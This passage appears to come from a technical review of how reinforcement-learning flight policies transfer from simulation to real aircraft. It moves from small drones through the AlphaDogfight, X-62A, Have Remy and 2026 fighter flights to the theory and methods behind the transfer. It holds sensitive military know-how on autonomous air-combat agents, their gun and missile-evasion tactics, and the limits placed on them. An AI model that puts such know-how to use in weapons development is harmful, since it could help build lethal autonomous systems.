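The tests took place at low speed. Even the Skywalker, at 18 metres per second, could gain only about 17 metres by converting all its speed into height, against more than 3 kilometres for a fighter at 250 metres per second. Tests on small drones therefore cannot show the effect of leaving that exchange out of a simulator. A quadrotor can also climb on rotor thrust alone, without first building up speed. None of these aircraft comes near the speed of sound, where drag and handling change sharply.

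During a 100-millisecond delay, the Skywalker moves 1.8 metres and the fighter moves 25. Whether that makes the fighter harder to control depends on both its speed and how quickly it responds.

Failures on small aircraft usually have minor consequences. Bøhn and colleagues could fly, see an oscillation, change the simulator and fly again, and a broken wing only meant a repair. Ren and colleagues let a policy that was still learning push a quadrotor towards its limits, which nobody would permit on a crewed fighter. Much of the good performance in the table depends on this cycle of trial and correction.

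Many of the quadrotor tests also took place under motion-capture cameras, which gave the policy a nearly exact position 100 or 200 times a second. When the aircraft relies on onboard sensors instead, they can become the largest source of error. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy that rights a quadrotor that has fallen over and returns it to a hover. Its real performance came close to simulation on most measures, but the quadrotor drifted further from its starting point than in simulation. The paper attributes this mainly to the optical-flow sensor, which estimates motion from the movement of the ground in a camera image. A fighter has better sensors, but it must also locate an opponent that is trying to avoid detection.

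Few of the tests used fixed-wing aircraft. The October 2026 study cites only attitude holding and landing as earlier successes of learned fixed-wing control in real flight. In *Quad2Plane*, Quessy and Richardson (2022) explain that such tests are rare because fixed-wing aircraft are often large and expensive, and because learning would tend to help most in slow flight close to the ground, where a mistake is most likely to do damage.

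One proposal is to have a quadrotor imitate the motion of a fixed-wing aircraft, so that a policy can learn in real air on a safer machine. In simulation, the quadrotor closely followed a recorded 60-second climbing turn that a Skywalker X8 had flown near a volcano in Guatemala, but the imitation controller ran 10 to 100 times too slowly to use in flight. Engineers have made full-size aircraft imitate the handling of others since the late 1950s, to train crews and to judge how a design will fly.

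## What have flights on full-size fighters shown?

The X-62A, one of those imitating aircraft, is a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other types. It has carried most of the AI agents (policies plus the software that runs them) described below. Agents first flew it in December 2022, and by late 2026 they had also flown an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, a Swedish Gripen E and a pair of uncrewed jets. These flights show that an agent trained in simulation can control a fighter and carry out recognisable tactics. None of the programmes has published a figure for how much performance is lost between simulator and aircraft.

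### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams entered agents that flew simulated F-16s in one-on-one dogfights, and the winner then fought a human pilot. The trials were meant to reduce the risk of a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution, which would end in live flight. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) describes Lockheed Martin's agent, which finished second.

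The simulator used JSBSim's F-16. Fifty times a second, an agent set the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle commands. It lost if it dropped below 1,000 feet or took too much damage. The gun was a cone with an opening angle of 2 degrees that reached from 500 to 3,000 feet, and at a distance of d feet it did damage every second of:

D = (3000 − d) / 2500

Each agent also received its opponent's position, velocity, attitude, rotation rates and remaining health, all without sensor noise. Aiming the gun requires such exact information because its cone is so narrow. If the 2 degrees are the cone's full width, its edge is only about 9 feet (2.7 metres) from the centre line at 500 feet, so an error of a few metres in the opponent's estimated position could turn a hit into a miss.

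In Lockheed Martin's agent, a selector chose among three low-level policies ten times a second. One policy tried to settle behind the opponent. The other two earned reward for pointing at the opponent from any direction, and learned to attack head-on. In the final, Heron Systems' agent was even more aggressive, and Lockheed's agent was usually shot down in the first head-on exchange of fire. Lockheed's agent scored 7 percent more shots than Heron's, but from further away, where they did less damage. Inside 800 feet, it tended to break off and prepare for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept attacking.

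Both agents beat an experienced Air Force pilot in a virtual-reality cockpit five fights to none. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) reports Heron's result.

Live-flight rules prohibit the close head-on attacks that won the AlphaDogfight final. When agents later fought a real F-16, they had to stay at least 1,000 feet from the other aircraft and above 10,000 feet, according to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a company account of its part in the flights. The AlphaDogfight altitude floor was 1,000 feet. In a head-on pass at constant speed, about 36 percent of the damage available under the AlphaDogfight formula comes from distances of less than 1,000 feet, so training on that formula strongly rewards an agent for flying closer than live tests allow. Pope and colleagues argue that their agent's caution would suit real tactics better,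 since a real pilot wants to survive.

The Lockheed Martin team also found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced slightly different outputs on different graphics processors, by about a millionth. Repeated 50 times per simulated second, these differences pushed the simulated F-16 off its expected path and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently, and it retrained its policies with inputs cut to six decimal places and actions to two.

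Real air disturbs an aircraft by much more than a millionth, so a live fight between well-matched opponents will diverge from the simulated version, however good the simulator is. Testers can measure the sim-to-real gap only by comparing results over many fights, and live programmes have flown few.

Pope and colleagues called narrowing the sim-to-real gap critical and planned to add domain randomisation and imperfect information to the simulator. They did not claim that their agent was ready for a real aircraft, and they expected to fly small aircraft before full-size ones.

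### The first flights on the X-62A

DARPA skipped the small aircraft and went straight to the X-62A, which saved a year or more according to its *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In December 2022, EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory each flew their own agents on the X-62A. The agents fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons from a range of starting positions, and a safety pilot on board could take over.

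Ryan Hefron, the programme manager, said the teams had no major issues but found "some differences compared to simulation-based results". He called this normal when moving from virtual to live flight. DARPA did not say which quantities differed or by how much.

AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, counted 12 flights between 1 and 16 December. That total includes flights for its own programme, whose agents fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range. Engineers could swap one agent for another in minutes, and the laboratory's team could revise an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours. One official on that team said flying the agents was critical to validating the difference between simulator and live flight. So at least one team set out to compare the two, but AFRL published no result.

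Some features of these flights probably made the transfer easier than it would be on an ordinary aircraft in combat. The X-62A's software made it behave like an F-16 during the tests. Engineers who can adjust an aircraft's responses can reduce its mismatch with the simulator without changing the simulator.

The agents in Air Combat Evolution also relied on the F-16's flight control system. An F-16 does not return to steady flight by itself after a disturbance, so a computer constantly moves the control surfaces to keep it flyable (Gregory Search, *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The agents commanded stick, rudder and throttle, as a pilot does, and the control system moved the surfaces. This inner-loop controller can reduce the effect of some of the errors in a simulator's aerodynamics. The network of Bøhn and colleagues moved the surfaces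 directly, without such a controller.

Search, an Air Force test pilot, also points out that the X-62A's agents did not have to find their opponent. They received the opponent's data directly, as fewer than 100 numbers, while real sensors might send megabits every second that need processing first. The opponent also did not try to hide or deceive. The flights therefore tested the simulator's flight dynamics and timing much more than its model of sensing.

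### The dogfight against a crewed F-16

The teams flew agents against a human pilot in 2023, less than a year after they first installed agents on the X-62A. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) gives the most detailed figures. The agents started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in just over a second, and 176 feet of it during a 100-millisecond delay.

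Safety pilots could disengage the AI at any time, and Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. This is a good safety result, but the sample is small. Even if all 21 of the programme's test flights had included a dogfight, 21 flights without a takeover would be consistent with a true takeover rate of up to about 13 percent per flight.

The teams also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those 21 flights, or roughly 4,800 lines per flight. This number is a poor measure of the sim-to-real gap, because engineers can retrain a neural network without changing any code and can rewrite an interface many times without affecting how the agent flies. Kohler does not say how many of the changes were to policies, interfaces or safety limits. He also gives no score for the dogfights, so it is unclear whether the agents fought as well as they had in simulation.

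### What the testers changed, and why

The clearest published example of correcting an agent after flight comes from Shield AI. Test pilots found that its agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot, which made live engagements difficult. They suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance from the opponent. Engineers built the rule into training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved in the next tests. The company concluded that simulation and flight do not match one-to-one.

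The example suggests a problem with the training task more than with the aerodynamics. Pope and colleagues had already put a similar rule into their AlphaDogfight reward. To keep the agent from overshooting, they reduced the reward for approaching an opponent from behind to half strength at 2,900 feet and to about 2 percent at 1,000 feet. Shield AI does not say whether its agent had closed just as fast in simulation. If it had, the pilots discovered a poor choice of reward, and a perfect flight model would not have prevented the fast approach.

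Before a live flight, Shield AI expected an agent to destroy its opponent in more than 90 percent of the fights it began on the offensive and to be destroyed in fewer than 10 percent of those it began on the defensive. The company also checked how smooth the controls were and how accurately the agent used its gun. Measuring the sim-to-real gap would also require the same percentages from live fights, which the company has not published.

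The altitude floor in live flights also changes the fight. An agent that may not go below 10,000 feet cannot use the denser air underneath and must start pulling out of a dive much earlier. It can still climb and dive above the floor, so the fight is far from constant altitude. But a policy that learned to fight down to 1,000 feet would have learned some tactics that the higher floor prohibits.

Engineers can also enforce such limits outside the policy. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter installed on the X-62A that predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery manoeuvre immediately. While the predicted path stays within the limits, the filter does not change the pilot's commands. As the path approaches a limit, the filter blends in more of the recovery manoeuvre. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, a human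 pilot deliberately tried to break limits on g, altitude and position, and the filter kept the aircraft within them every time.

No learned policy flew under the filter in those tests, although its designers intend it for both AI and human pilots. The filter makes its predictions with a model of the aircraft, so it has a small sim-to-real gap of its own.

### Have Remy: from randomised simulation to a real jet

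Have Remy, which ran through 2025, was the flight project most directly concerned with sim-to-real transfer. Students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, to train agents that evade missiles. The project aimed to show that agents trained in simplified, randomised simulations could use what they had learned on the X-62A. Aerospace America magazine interviewed several participants.

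Lockheed Martin first trained dozens of agents. James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, said that varying the simulated conditions forces an agent to adapt, in the hope that the real aircraft will behave within the range the agent has practised. Neither the participants nor the company described which physics the simplified simulator left out, so readers cannot tell from this project which simplifications are safe.

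The best agents moved up from low-fidelity to medium- and then high-fidelity simulation, which exposes weak agents before anyone pays for a flight. In the last stage, students sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the agents fly the manoeuvres the students expected to see in the air. At least five agents then flew in about six live flights in autumn 2025.

Training for Have Remy was far quicker than for AlphaDogfight. Pope and colleagues needed up to a month to train each low-level policy for AlphaDogfight, mainly because JSBSim required so much computing. Lockheed Martin says it shaped the Have Remy agents' training in hours, with billions of simulated missions. Its February 2026 statement, quoted by the aviation news site The Aviationist, also mentions a high-fidelity F-16 simulator for testing before flight.

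On each flight the crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent then flew the aircraft in response to a simulated missile. The run ended when the agent dodged the missile, the missile hit the aircraft, or the aircraft exceeded a safety limit. The crew then took back control.

Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, said that the agents mostly behaved as expected, such as by rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving from side to side. Sometimes they made manoeuvres he did not recognise as traditional ways to evade a missile. Wang described one agent that, to turn left, banked right and pushed, where a pilot would bank left and pull. This produced negative g, which lifted the crew out of their seats, and the turn became a dive.

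The point-mass equations show why this works. Suppose an aircraft flies level at 250 metres per second, banks 60 degrees to the right and pushes to a load factor of −1. Its lift points down and to the left, so the heading swings left at 1.9 degrees per second while the flight path bends downward at 3.4 degrees per second. In an ordinary level turn at 60 degrees of bank, the heading would change at 3.9 degrees per second with no loss of height. The outside turn therefore changes heading slowly but starts a dive quickly, and a constant-altitude simulator could not produce it.

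A human pilot avoids such a turn partly because the body tolerates much less negative g than positive g. An agent has no such reason unless its reward penalizes negative g or its limits restrict it. The turn may also be evidence that transfer worked. If the agent had flown it in simulation, the real aircraft reproduced an odd simulated behavior, as the small fixed-wing aircraft in the October 2026 study did with its swinging rudder. Wang did not say whether anyone had seen the turn before the flight.

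Wang, Wu and Matthew Beard, a Lockheed Martin manager, said that the method had transferred the agents from simulation to flight. They stressed that the flights were testing this transfer, and that some of the missiles were impossible to evade. Lockheed Martin went further and claimed "robust sim-to-real transfer" over more than 100 test points. The participants know the flights best, but they were judging a method they had designed, and they gave no success rates for simulation or flight.

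A comparison of simulated and real performance probably exists. The company says students gave feedback on monitoring software that shows how closely an agent's real performance matches its simulated performance. Engineers also adjusted the simulation to match behaviour they had seen in flight. Both activities require measuring the difference.

### Flights in 2026

*AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that an AI agent in the X-62A flew 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet trainer in eight flights in April 2026, as part of a project called HAVE HEAT. An infrared pod under the X-62A tracked the T-38 and passed its data to the agent, so the agent did not need simulated target information. The Air Force announced the result in August.

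A passive infrared sensor removes one of the main advantages earlier agents had, because it shows an opponent's direction but does not measure its distance directly. Search notes that such sensors can also lose a target that stands out poorly against the sky. The figure of 27 counts completed intercepts. Without the number of attempts and the accuracy of the final positions, it can't be used to calculate a success rate for comparison with simulation. A parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operators.

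The X-62A is unique, and the Air Force wants to test agents on ordinary aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had controlled an F-16 converted under a programme called VENOM. A kit connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and the pilot on board can hand over or take back control with a switch. DARPA published photographs and statements, but not the number of flights, the manoeuvres flown or a comparison with simulation. James Valpiani, who managed the work, said that many hard questions remained about how combat AI performs and how far people can trust it.

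DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme, which deals with combat beyond visual range, will use the VENOM aircraft. DARPA's *AIR* page lists the problems that earlier research avoided, including real sensors, larger fights, changing conditions and uncertain knowledge of the opponent. One of the programme's two technical aims is to build fast, accurate models that capture uncertainty and improve with new data. DARPA would be unlikely to set this aim if it considered existing simulators good enough.

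Patrick Highland, who now manages AIR, said in Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US* that the flights would move from single aircraft to several flying together. AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*.

The Swedish manufacturer Saab has flown its own agents on the Gripen E, an operational fighter. *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*, published in November 2026 by Halldale, a training and simulation publisher, describes an agent that controlled the aircraft in scenarios beyond visual range after millions of hours of simulated flight. Halldale writes that flight has now "validated" this ability, which could mean anything from the agent completing the test to its results matching the simulator's within a stated margin. The article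 gives no flight figures that would settle which. Halldale also writes that Saab's agents use various AI techniques, so the one that flew may not have been a neural network alone.

On 26 October 2026, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew two uncrewed FQ-44A jets, built by the US defence company Anduril, in formation over a test range in Nevada. The FQ-44A is a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed type that the US Air Force intends to fly alongside crewed fighters. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reports that the pair also carried out tactics for air combat beyond visual range. Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026), in *FQ-44A Fury*, adds that an operator on the ground gave general instructions without having to guide the aircraft continuously.

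Unlike the X-62A and VENOM tests, the October formation flight had no pilot on board who could take the controls. Shield AI built up to it over months. The company's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril's YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) reports a first flight in February on one YFQ-44A. *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that an F-22 pilot directed an FQ-44A a few weeks before the October test. The article attributes the claim about the formation flight to Shield AI.

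Shield AI has said that it uses reinforcement learning where appropriate, and it is unclear from accounts of the October flight which decisions were learned and which were programmed. Conventional control can also hold formation, for instance. The flight shows that the software and the aircraft work together, but it is weaker evidence that a learned policy transfers from simulation to a real aircraft.

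### Published figures and missing ones

| Flights | Human oversight | Figures published | Statement about simulation and flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | Safety pilot on board | 12 flights, shared by two programmes | "Some differences", not specified |
| X-62A against a crewed F-16, 2023 | Safety pilots on board | 21 flights; over 100,000 lines of software changed; closest distance 2,000 feet; no takeovers in dogfights | Not a one-to-one match, according to Shield AI |
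| Have Remy, autumn 2025 | Crew on board | About six flights; at least five agents; over 100 test points | Transfer worked, according to participants |
| HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | X-62A test crew | 27 intercepts in eight flights | None |
| VENOM F-16, announced July 2026 | Pilot with a switch | None on performance | None |
| Two FQ-44A jets, October 2026 | Operator on the ground | Two aircraft | None |
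| Gripen E, announced November 2026 | Not specified | Millions of simulated flight hours | "Validated" in flight |

The published figures are counts of flights, aircraft and completed tasks. None compares the same measure in simulation and in flight, as *ASTER* did for a quadrotor's lap time. Air forces have reasons to keep such comparisons private, since an opponent could exploit a measured weakness in an agent.

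Many of these tests used simulated opponents, which would make the sim-to-real gap easier to measure. A simulated missile or aircraft can start from the same place and follow the same rules in the simulator and in live flight, whereas a human pilot flies each fight differently. Testers could run one agent through each scenario many times in simulation, fly it several times on the aircraft, and report the success rate and number of attempts for each. Have Remy had the agents, the scenarios and more than 100 test points, so its teams may already have the data for the first published estimate of the gap on a fighter.

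## What narrows the gap, and what can it not repair?

Engineers have several ways to narrow the sim-to-real gap, and ablation studies have measured the effect of most of them. These methods deal well with a wrong mass, an unmodelled delay or a badly matched controller, but none of them adds altitude to a constant-altitude simulator.

### How small model errors grow

A result called the simulation lemma limits how far a policy's value in a simulator can be from its value in reality, where value means the expected return from a given state. Let δ be the largest error in the simulator's next-state probabilities at any step. It is measured as total variation, the share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next states. If rewards are correct and lie between 0 and R, then:

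|V_real − V_sim| ≤ γδR / (1 − γ)²

At each step, the real aircraft has at most a δ chance of reaching a different state from the simulated one. Once they diverge, their returns can differ by at most R/(1 − γ), the most a policy could still collect. Summing this risk over all future steps, with discounting, gives the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

With δ = 0.01, R = 1 and γ = 0.95, the value can be off by up to 3.8 out of a possible 20. With γ = 0.995, the discount factor in the Swiss group's JSBSim work, the bound is 398, which is useless because the largest possible return is 200.

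Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the problem to double counting. The usual proof charges for a fresh divergence at every step, even when simulator and reality have already parted. They track instead how much probability the two still share, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps, and arrive at a bound that nobody can improve:

R/(1 − γ) − R/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

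For the same two cases it gives 3.2 out of 20 and 133 out of 200. A 1 percent error per step can still remove two-thirds of the possible return when the policy plans far ahead. In the worst case, an aircraft in one world keeps earning reward forever, while in the other it has a 1 percent chance at each step of entering a state that earns nothing and has no exit. A simulator that left out a small chance of an unrecoverable stall would be wrong in this way.

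Training in the simulator adds to the loss. Lobel and Parr show that the policy that is best in the simulator can fall short of the policy that is best in reality by up to twice the bound, because the simulator may overestimate the first policy's performance and underestimate the second's.

The lemma is a poor guide to small, steady errors. Total variation measures how often the predicted state is wrong, not by how much, so a deterministic simulator that misplaces the aircraft by a millimetre has δ = 1. Feedback corrects most such errors at the next step. The lemma fits better when an error changes what happens next, as a stall does.

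*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) explains that the difference between a policy's value in the simulator and in the real system is a discounted sum of the simulator's one-step errors along the path the policy flies in the real system. A simulator can therefore be badly wrong about situations the policy never meets in real flight without widening this difference.

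### Why training makes it worse

Training favours manoeuvres that the simulator overrates, even when the simulator's errors average zero. Suppose two manoeuvres are each worth 10 in real flight, and the simulator independently scores each one 9 or 11 with equal chance. Training picks the higher-scoring manoeuvre, and three times out of four at least one scores 11. The chosen manoeuvre therefore scores 10.5 on average in simulation, half a point more than it is worth in real flight. With ten such manoeuvres, the chosen one almost always scores 11.

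Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimisation bias. They train on n simulators whose parameters ξ they draw at random, and define the bias as:

E[max over policies of the average score on n simulators] − max over policies of E[score]

The bias from training on a sample of n simulators is never negative, and it tends to shrink as n grows. One algorithm estimates how far a policy has overfitted to its training simulators and stops training when the estimate is small enough. Its policies balanced a real ball on a plate and a real pendulum on a cart without further training. The theory assumes that the real machine comes from the same distribution as the simulators, so it accounts for overfitting to a sample of simulators but not for errors they all share.

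In flight, the bias often appears as abrupt, extreme commands. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy…*, describe policies that jump from full thrust to none in a single step, which a real quadrotor may not survive even if a simulated one does. They compared ways of preventing this on a real Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor. Penalising the change between successive commands worked best, with an average error of 5.1 cm on a fast figure of eight, compared with 31 cm for clipping extreme commands. The aircraft failed at every speed when a filter smoothed the commands after the policy had chosen them.

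### Measuring the aircraft

The most direct remedy is system identification: measuring the real aircraft's properties and putting them into the simulator. Chen, Yu and colleagues did this for mass, inertia, thrust coefficient (how much thrust a propeller produces at a given speed) and motor response time. A policy trained on the measured values flew a 5.5-second figure of eight with an average error of 2.8 cm.

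They then made one value at a time 30 percent too large and trained again. They also tried domain randomisation, which draws a new value from a range in each training episode, around both the wrong values and the right ones. All the errors below come from real flights, in centimetres:

| Property | 30 percent too large | Too large, randomised by ±30 percent | Correct, randomised by ±30 percent | Correct, randomised by ±10 percent |
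|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Failed | Failed | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| Inertia | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Motor response time | 3.6 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Thrust coefficient | 10.7 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 3.4 |

With the wrong mass, the policy could not fly, and with the wrong thrust coefficient, its error nearly quadrupled. Errors in the other two properties had little effect. Randomisation helped when the thrust coefficient was wrong but not when the mass was wrong, although the range around the wrong mass should have included the correct value. When the values were correct, randomising them made every result worse.

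Chen, Yu and colleagues flew one policy per setting, picked at random from three training runs, so a difference of a centimetre in the table may be due to chance. Their measure also counts only horizontal distance, so the table leaves out errors in height, where a wrong thrust coefficient would show most directly.

### Randomising what nobody can measure

Randomisation is the usual way to handle properties that change during a flight or are hard to measure. *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, varies each drag coefficient by up to 50 percent in either direction and the delay between 4 and 36 milliseconds.

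*Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) reports a test of whether randomizing gravity during training helps. The researchers had measured on a bench how much thrust the rotors of their 1.7 kg quadrotor produce at different speeds. In flight the rotors deliver less, because the battery voltage sags and the frame disturbs the airflow. The researchers trained one policy with normal gravity and another with randomly varied gravity, which for a hovering aircraft is much like varying its thrust. The policy trained with normal gravity flew well below its goal. The other began with a thrust command of 1.3 g and climbed to the goal height.

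*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) explains when domain randomization should work. It treats a simulator as a set of possible worlds, one for each setting of the simulator's parameters. Training seeks the policy with the best average value over the set. That policy generally has a memory, because the aircraft's past responses indicate which world it is in. A policy without memory has to use one compromise for all the worlds.

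Chen, Hu and colleagues prove that over H steps this ideal policy loses at most about √H in total reward compared with the best policy for the real world, ignoring constants and logarithms. This bound grows more slowly than H, the worst possible loss, so the average loss per step shrinks as the task gets longer.

The proof needs two assumptions that matter for flying: the real world must be one of the worlds in the set, and the system must be able to get from any state to any other in limited time. A crash breaks the second assumption because the aircraft cannot return to flight, so a policy that learns which world it is in by trying things out may crash before it can use what it learned. The paper shows that without this assumption, the loss can grow in proportion to H.

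Wide ranges also have a drawback. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) points out that with many parameters, uniform random sampling almost never lands near the real system. If ten parameters each have to fall within the right tenth of their range, one episode in ten billion qualifies on average. Whoever chooses the ranges therefore needs good prior knowledge of the aircraft.

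Randomisation is not always necessary, either. *Crazyflow* (2026) trained its state-based policies in an accurate simulator without randomising the dynamics, and the same tracking policy then flew real drones with altered hardware. Its error rose most with added mass, but it stayed stable and still beat a conventional controller. This agrees with the approach in the table above, which is to measure first and then randomise the sensitive values that are still in doubt.

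### Modelling delay and sensor noise

In *Learning to Fly in Seconds*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2023) trained a policy in 18 seconds on a laptop to set the motor speeds of a 27-gram Crazyflie directly. The motors take about 0.15 seconds to complete 63 percent of a commanded change in speed, and the policy issues many more commands in that time.

The simulator therefore included the motor lag, and the policy received a list of its own recent commands. Both were essential. Without the lag in simulation, the policy failed all ten real flights in each of three tests. Without the list of past commands, it succeeded in five of ten flights in each of the first two tests and in none in the third.

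The list helps because commands already on their way will move the aircraft before a new one takes effect. A policy that knows only the current position and speed lacks part of the state. The list has to cover the longest delay. *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) sets its length N by a formula, where d_max is the longest delay and Δt the time between commands:

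N = ⌊d_max / Δt⌋ + 2

The policy keeps four past commands because it issues 60 commands a second and the simulator samples a delay of 30 to 40 milliseconds for each episode.

Chen, Yu and colleagues found the opposite in simulation, where adding the previous command to the inputs made training slightly worse. But their policy commanded total thrust and rotation rates, while a faster controller ran the motors. The memory a policy needs probably depends on the lag between its commands and the aircraft's motion.

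Sensor noise is easier to handle. Eschmann and colleagues add random errors to the policy's inputs during training, while the critic, which is used only in simulation, gets the exact state. In the fixed-wing simulations of El Hariry and colleagues, noise barely affected performance while delay raised the error tenfold, which also suggests that an engineer with limited time should model delay first.

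### Learning the remaining error from flight

After all this, some error is left that no listed parameter explains. A residual model is a small network that learns it from flight data and adds it to the simulator's equations. Kaufmann and colleagues used such corrections for their racing drone. Ren and colleagues fit theirs while the quadrotor flies. Their basic model has only thrust and gravity, and the network adds a correction to the acceleration and another to the rotation rate:

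acceleration = thrust + gravity + a_res(position, velocity, attitude, command)

The network learns to predict the next recorded state from the current one. Fitting it takes about three seconds, and retraining the policy takes about six. Each simulated flight is short and starts from a recent state of the real aircraft, so errors don't build up much and the policy is less likely to learn to exploit them.

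In simulation, they tested the correction by removing it. In a wind of 5 metres per second, the aircraft got stuck at 4.7 metres per second without the correction. With it, tracking error fell by about three quarters after one update, and the aircraft eventually reached 6.8 metres per second. They then clipped the real quadrotor's propellers and attached a payload of 31 percent of its weight, and a single update again removed most of the new error.

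Ren and colleagues list as a limitation that their network learns only from stable flights, so its training data covers the edges of the flight envelope least. This would matter more for a fighter, which spends much of its time in combat at those edges.

Adaptation can also change the policy's behaviour directly during flight. *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (2026) tests this on Crazyflies that face changing wind, a hanging payload and a path that passes 7 cm above a box, where the air cushion adds lift. The tracking error was 6 to 9 cm with the adaptive updates and 10 to 15 cm without them.

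*RAPTOR* (2025) uses one policy for ten different real quadrotors, and the policy adapts to each in flight. Its tracking error is slightly higher than that of a policy trained for a single aircraft. Most of the error is horizontal, because adapting to each aircraft's thrust and battery level cancels most of the height error.

### Climbing through better simulators

Air-combat programmes test policies in simulators of increasing fidelity and drop the ones that fail, a safeguard that small-drone researchers often skip. Have Remy did this before its missile-evasion flights. In DARPA's dogfighting programme, according to Search, teams went from software-in-the-loop to hardware-in-the-loop simulation and then to live flight. One team trained a new kind of network and flew it within six months, which was fast for a programme where training could take years. Search criticises this build-up for fixing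 the observations, actions and task in advance, which left teams little room to experiment.

Nobody appears to have measured how much the ladder adds. Measuring this would require flying rejected agents as well as selected ones, and no programme has published such a test.

Retesting agents in a better simulator helps partly for a statistical reason. Suppose 24 agents each win 80 percent of their fights in the long run, and each flies 100 test fights. The best of them will score about 88 percent by luck, which is optimisation bias in the choice between agents. New fights in the better simulator remove that luck. They also expose errors in the simpler simulator, except those that both simulators share.

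Testing policies on a ladder of increasingly realistic simulators helps engineers choose among them but does not improve them. If engineers continue training at the higher levels, a policy can learn from the better physics, provided its inputs and commands can represent it. A policy with no altitude input, for example, would have no way to tell climbing opponents from level ones, even in the better simulator.

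### Matching the inner-loop controller

Many combat policies leave the detailed flying to an inner-loop controller, so differences between aircraft reach the policy only if the controller lets them through. The test in *BVR Sim*, from August 2026, shows how much rests on the controller. A policy trained only on the F-16 flew five aircraft models, with 960 one-on-one fights for each combination. In one condition every aircraft had controller settings of its own. In the other, all five used the F-16's. The last column gives the results of a scripted rule in the policy's place. The figures are percentages of fights won:

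| Aircraft | Own controller settings | F-16 settings | Scripted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 52.8 | 53.1 | 31.9 |
| F-15 | 47.4 | 24.9 | 3.8 |
| F/A-18 | 22.0 | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| F-22 | 80.1 | 0.0 | 44.3 |
| F-4N | 32.5 | 26.0 | 8.8 |

On the four aircraft new to the policy, the wrong settings cut the average win rate from 45.5 to 13.2 percent. The F-22 went from the best result in the table to no wins. The two F-16 figures come from identical conditions, so the 0.3-point difference between them is due to chance.

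The developers also trained a policy on all five aircraft, a kind of randomisation. With matched controllers, it won 55.3 percent on average across the five, compared with 47.0 percent for the F-16 policy. But training on varied aircraft did not make up for a mismatched controller. With F-16 controller settings, the policy won 0.3 percent in the F-22, an aircraft it had trained on.

The developers claim only that one set of high-level commands can stay useful across aircraft when each has a suitable controller, and they explicitly don't claim a policy that works on every aircraft. The experiment is old and they could recover only the totals, so nobody can check whether the F-22s crashed, wandered off or were outfought. It also doesn't compare several training runs. The win rates depend on both how well the policy transferred and how good the aircraft is. Both the policy and the scripted rule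 did better in the F-22 than in the F-16, the aircraft the policy had learned on.

The controller absorbed differences in how an aircraft carries out a climb, but the policy still had to decide when to climb.

### Why no setting restores altitude

Errors in mass, drag, delay and controller settings are errors in parameter values, so training a policy on values randomised over a range that contains the correct one can prepare it for them. Chen, Hu and colleagues make the same assumption in their proof, where they take the real world to be one of the simulator's possible worlds.

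Leaving out altitude is a structural error, and it violates that assumption. A designer can vary the turn rates, speeds and kill probabilities of a constant-altitude simulator as widely as computing time allows, but none of the resulting versions will model changes in altitude.

Two situations illustrate the consequence. In both, an aircraft flies east at 6,000 metres and 250 metres per second, and an opponent 2 km ahead on the map flies east at 200 metres per second. The opponent is at the same height in the first situation and 1,500 metres higher in the second.

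| | Level opponent | Higher opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and bearing on the map | 2 km, straight ahead | 2 km, straight ahead |
| Speeds and headings | 250 and 200 m/s, both east | 250 and 200 m/s, both east |
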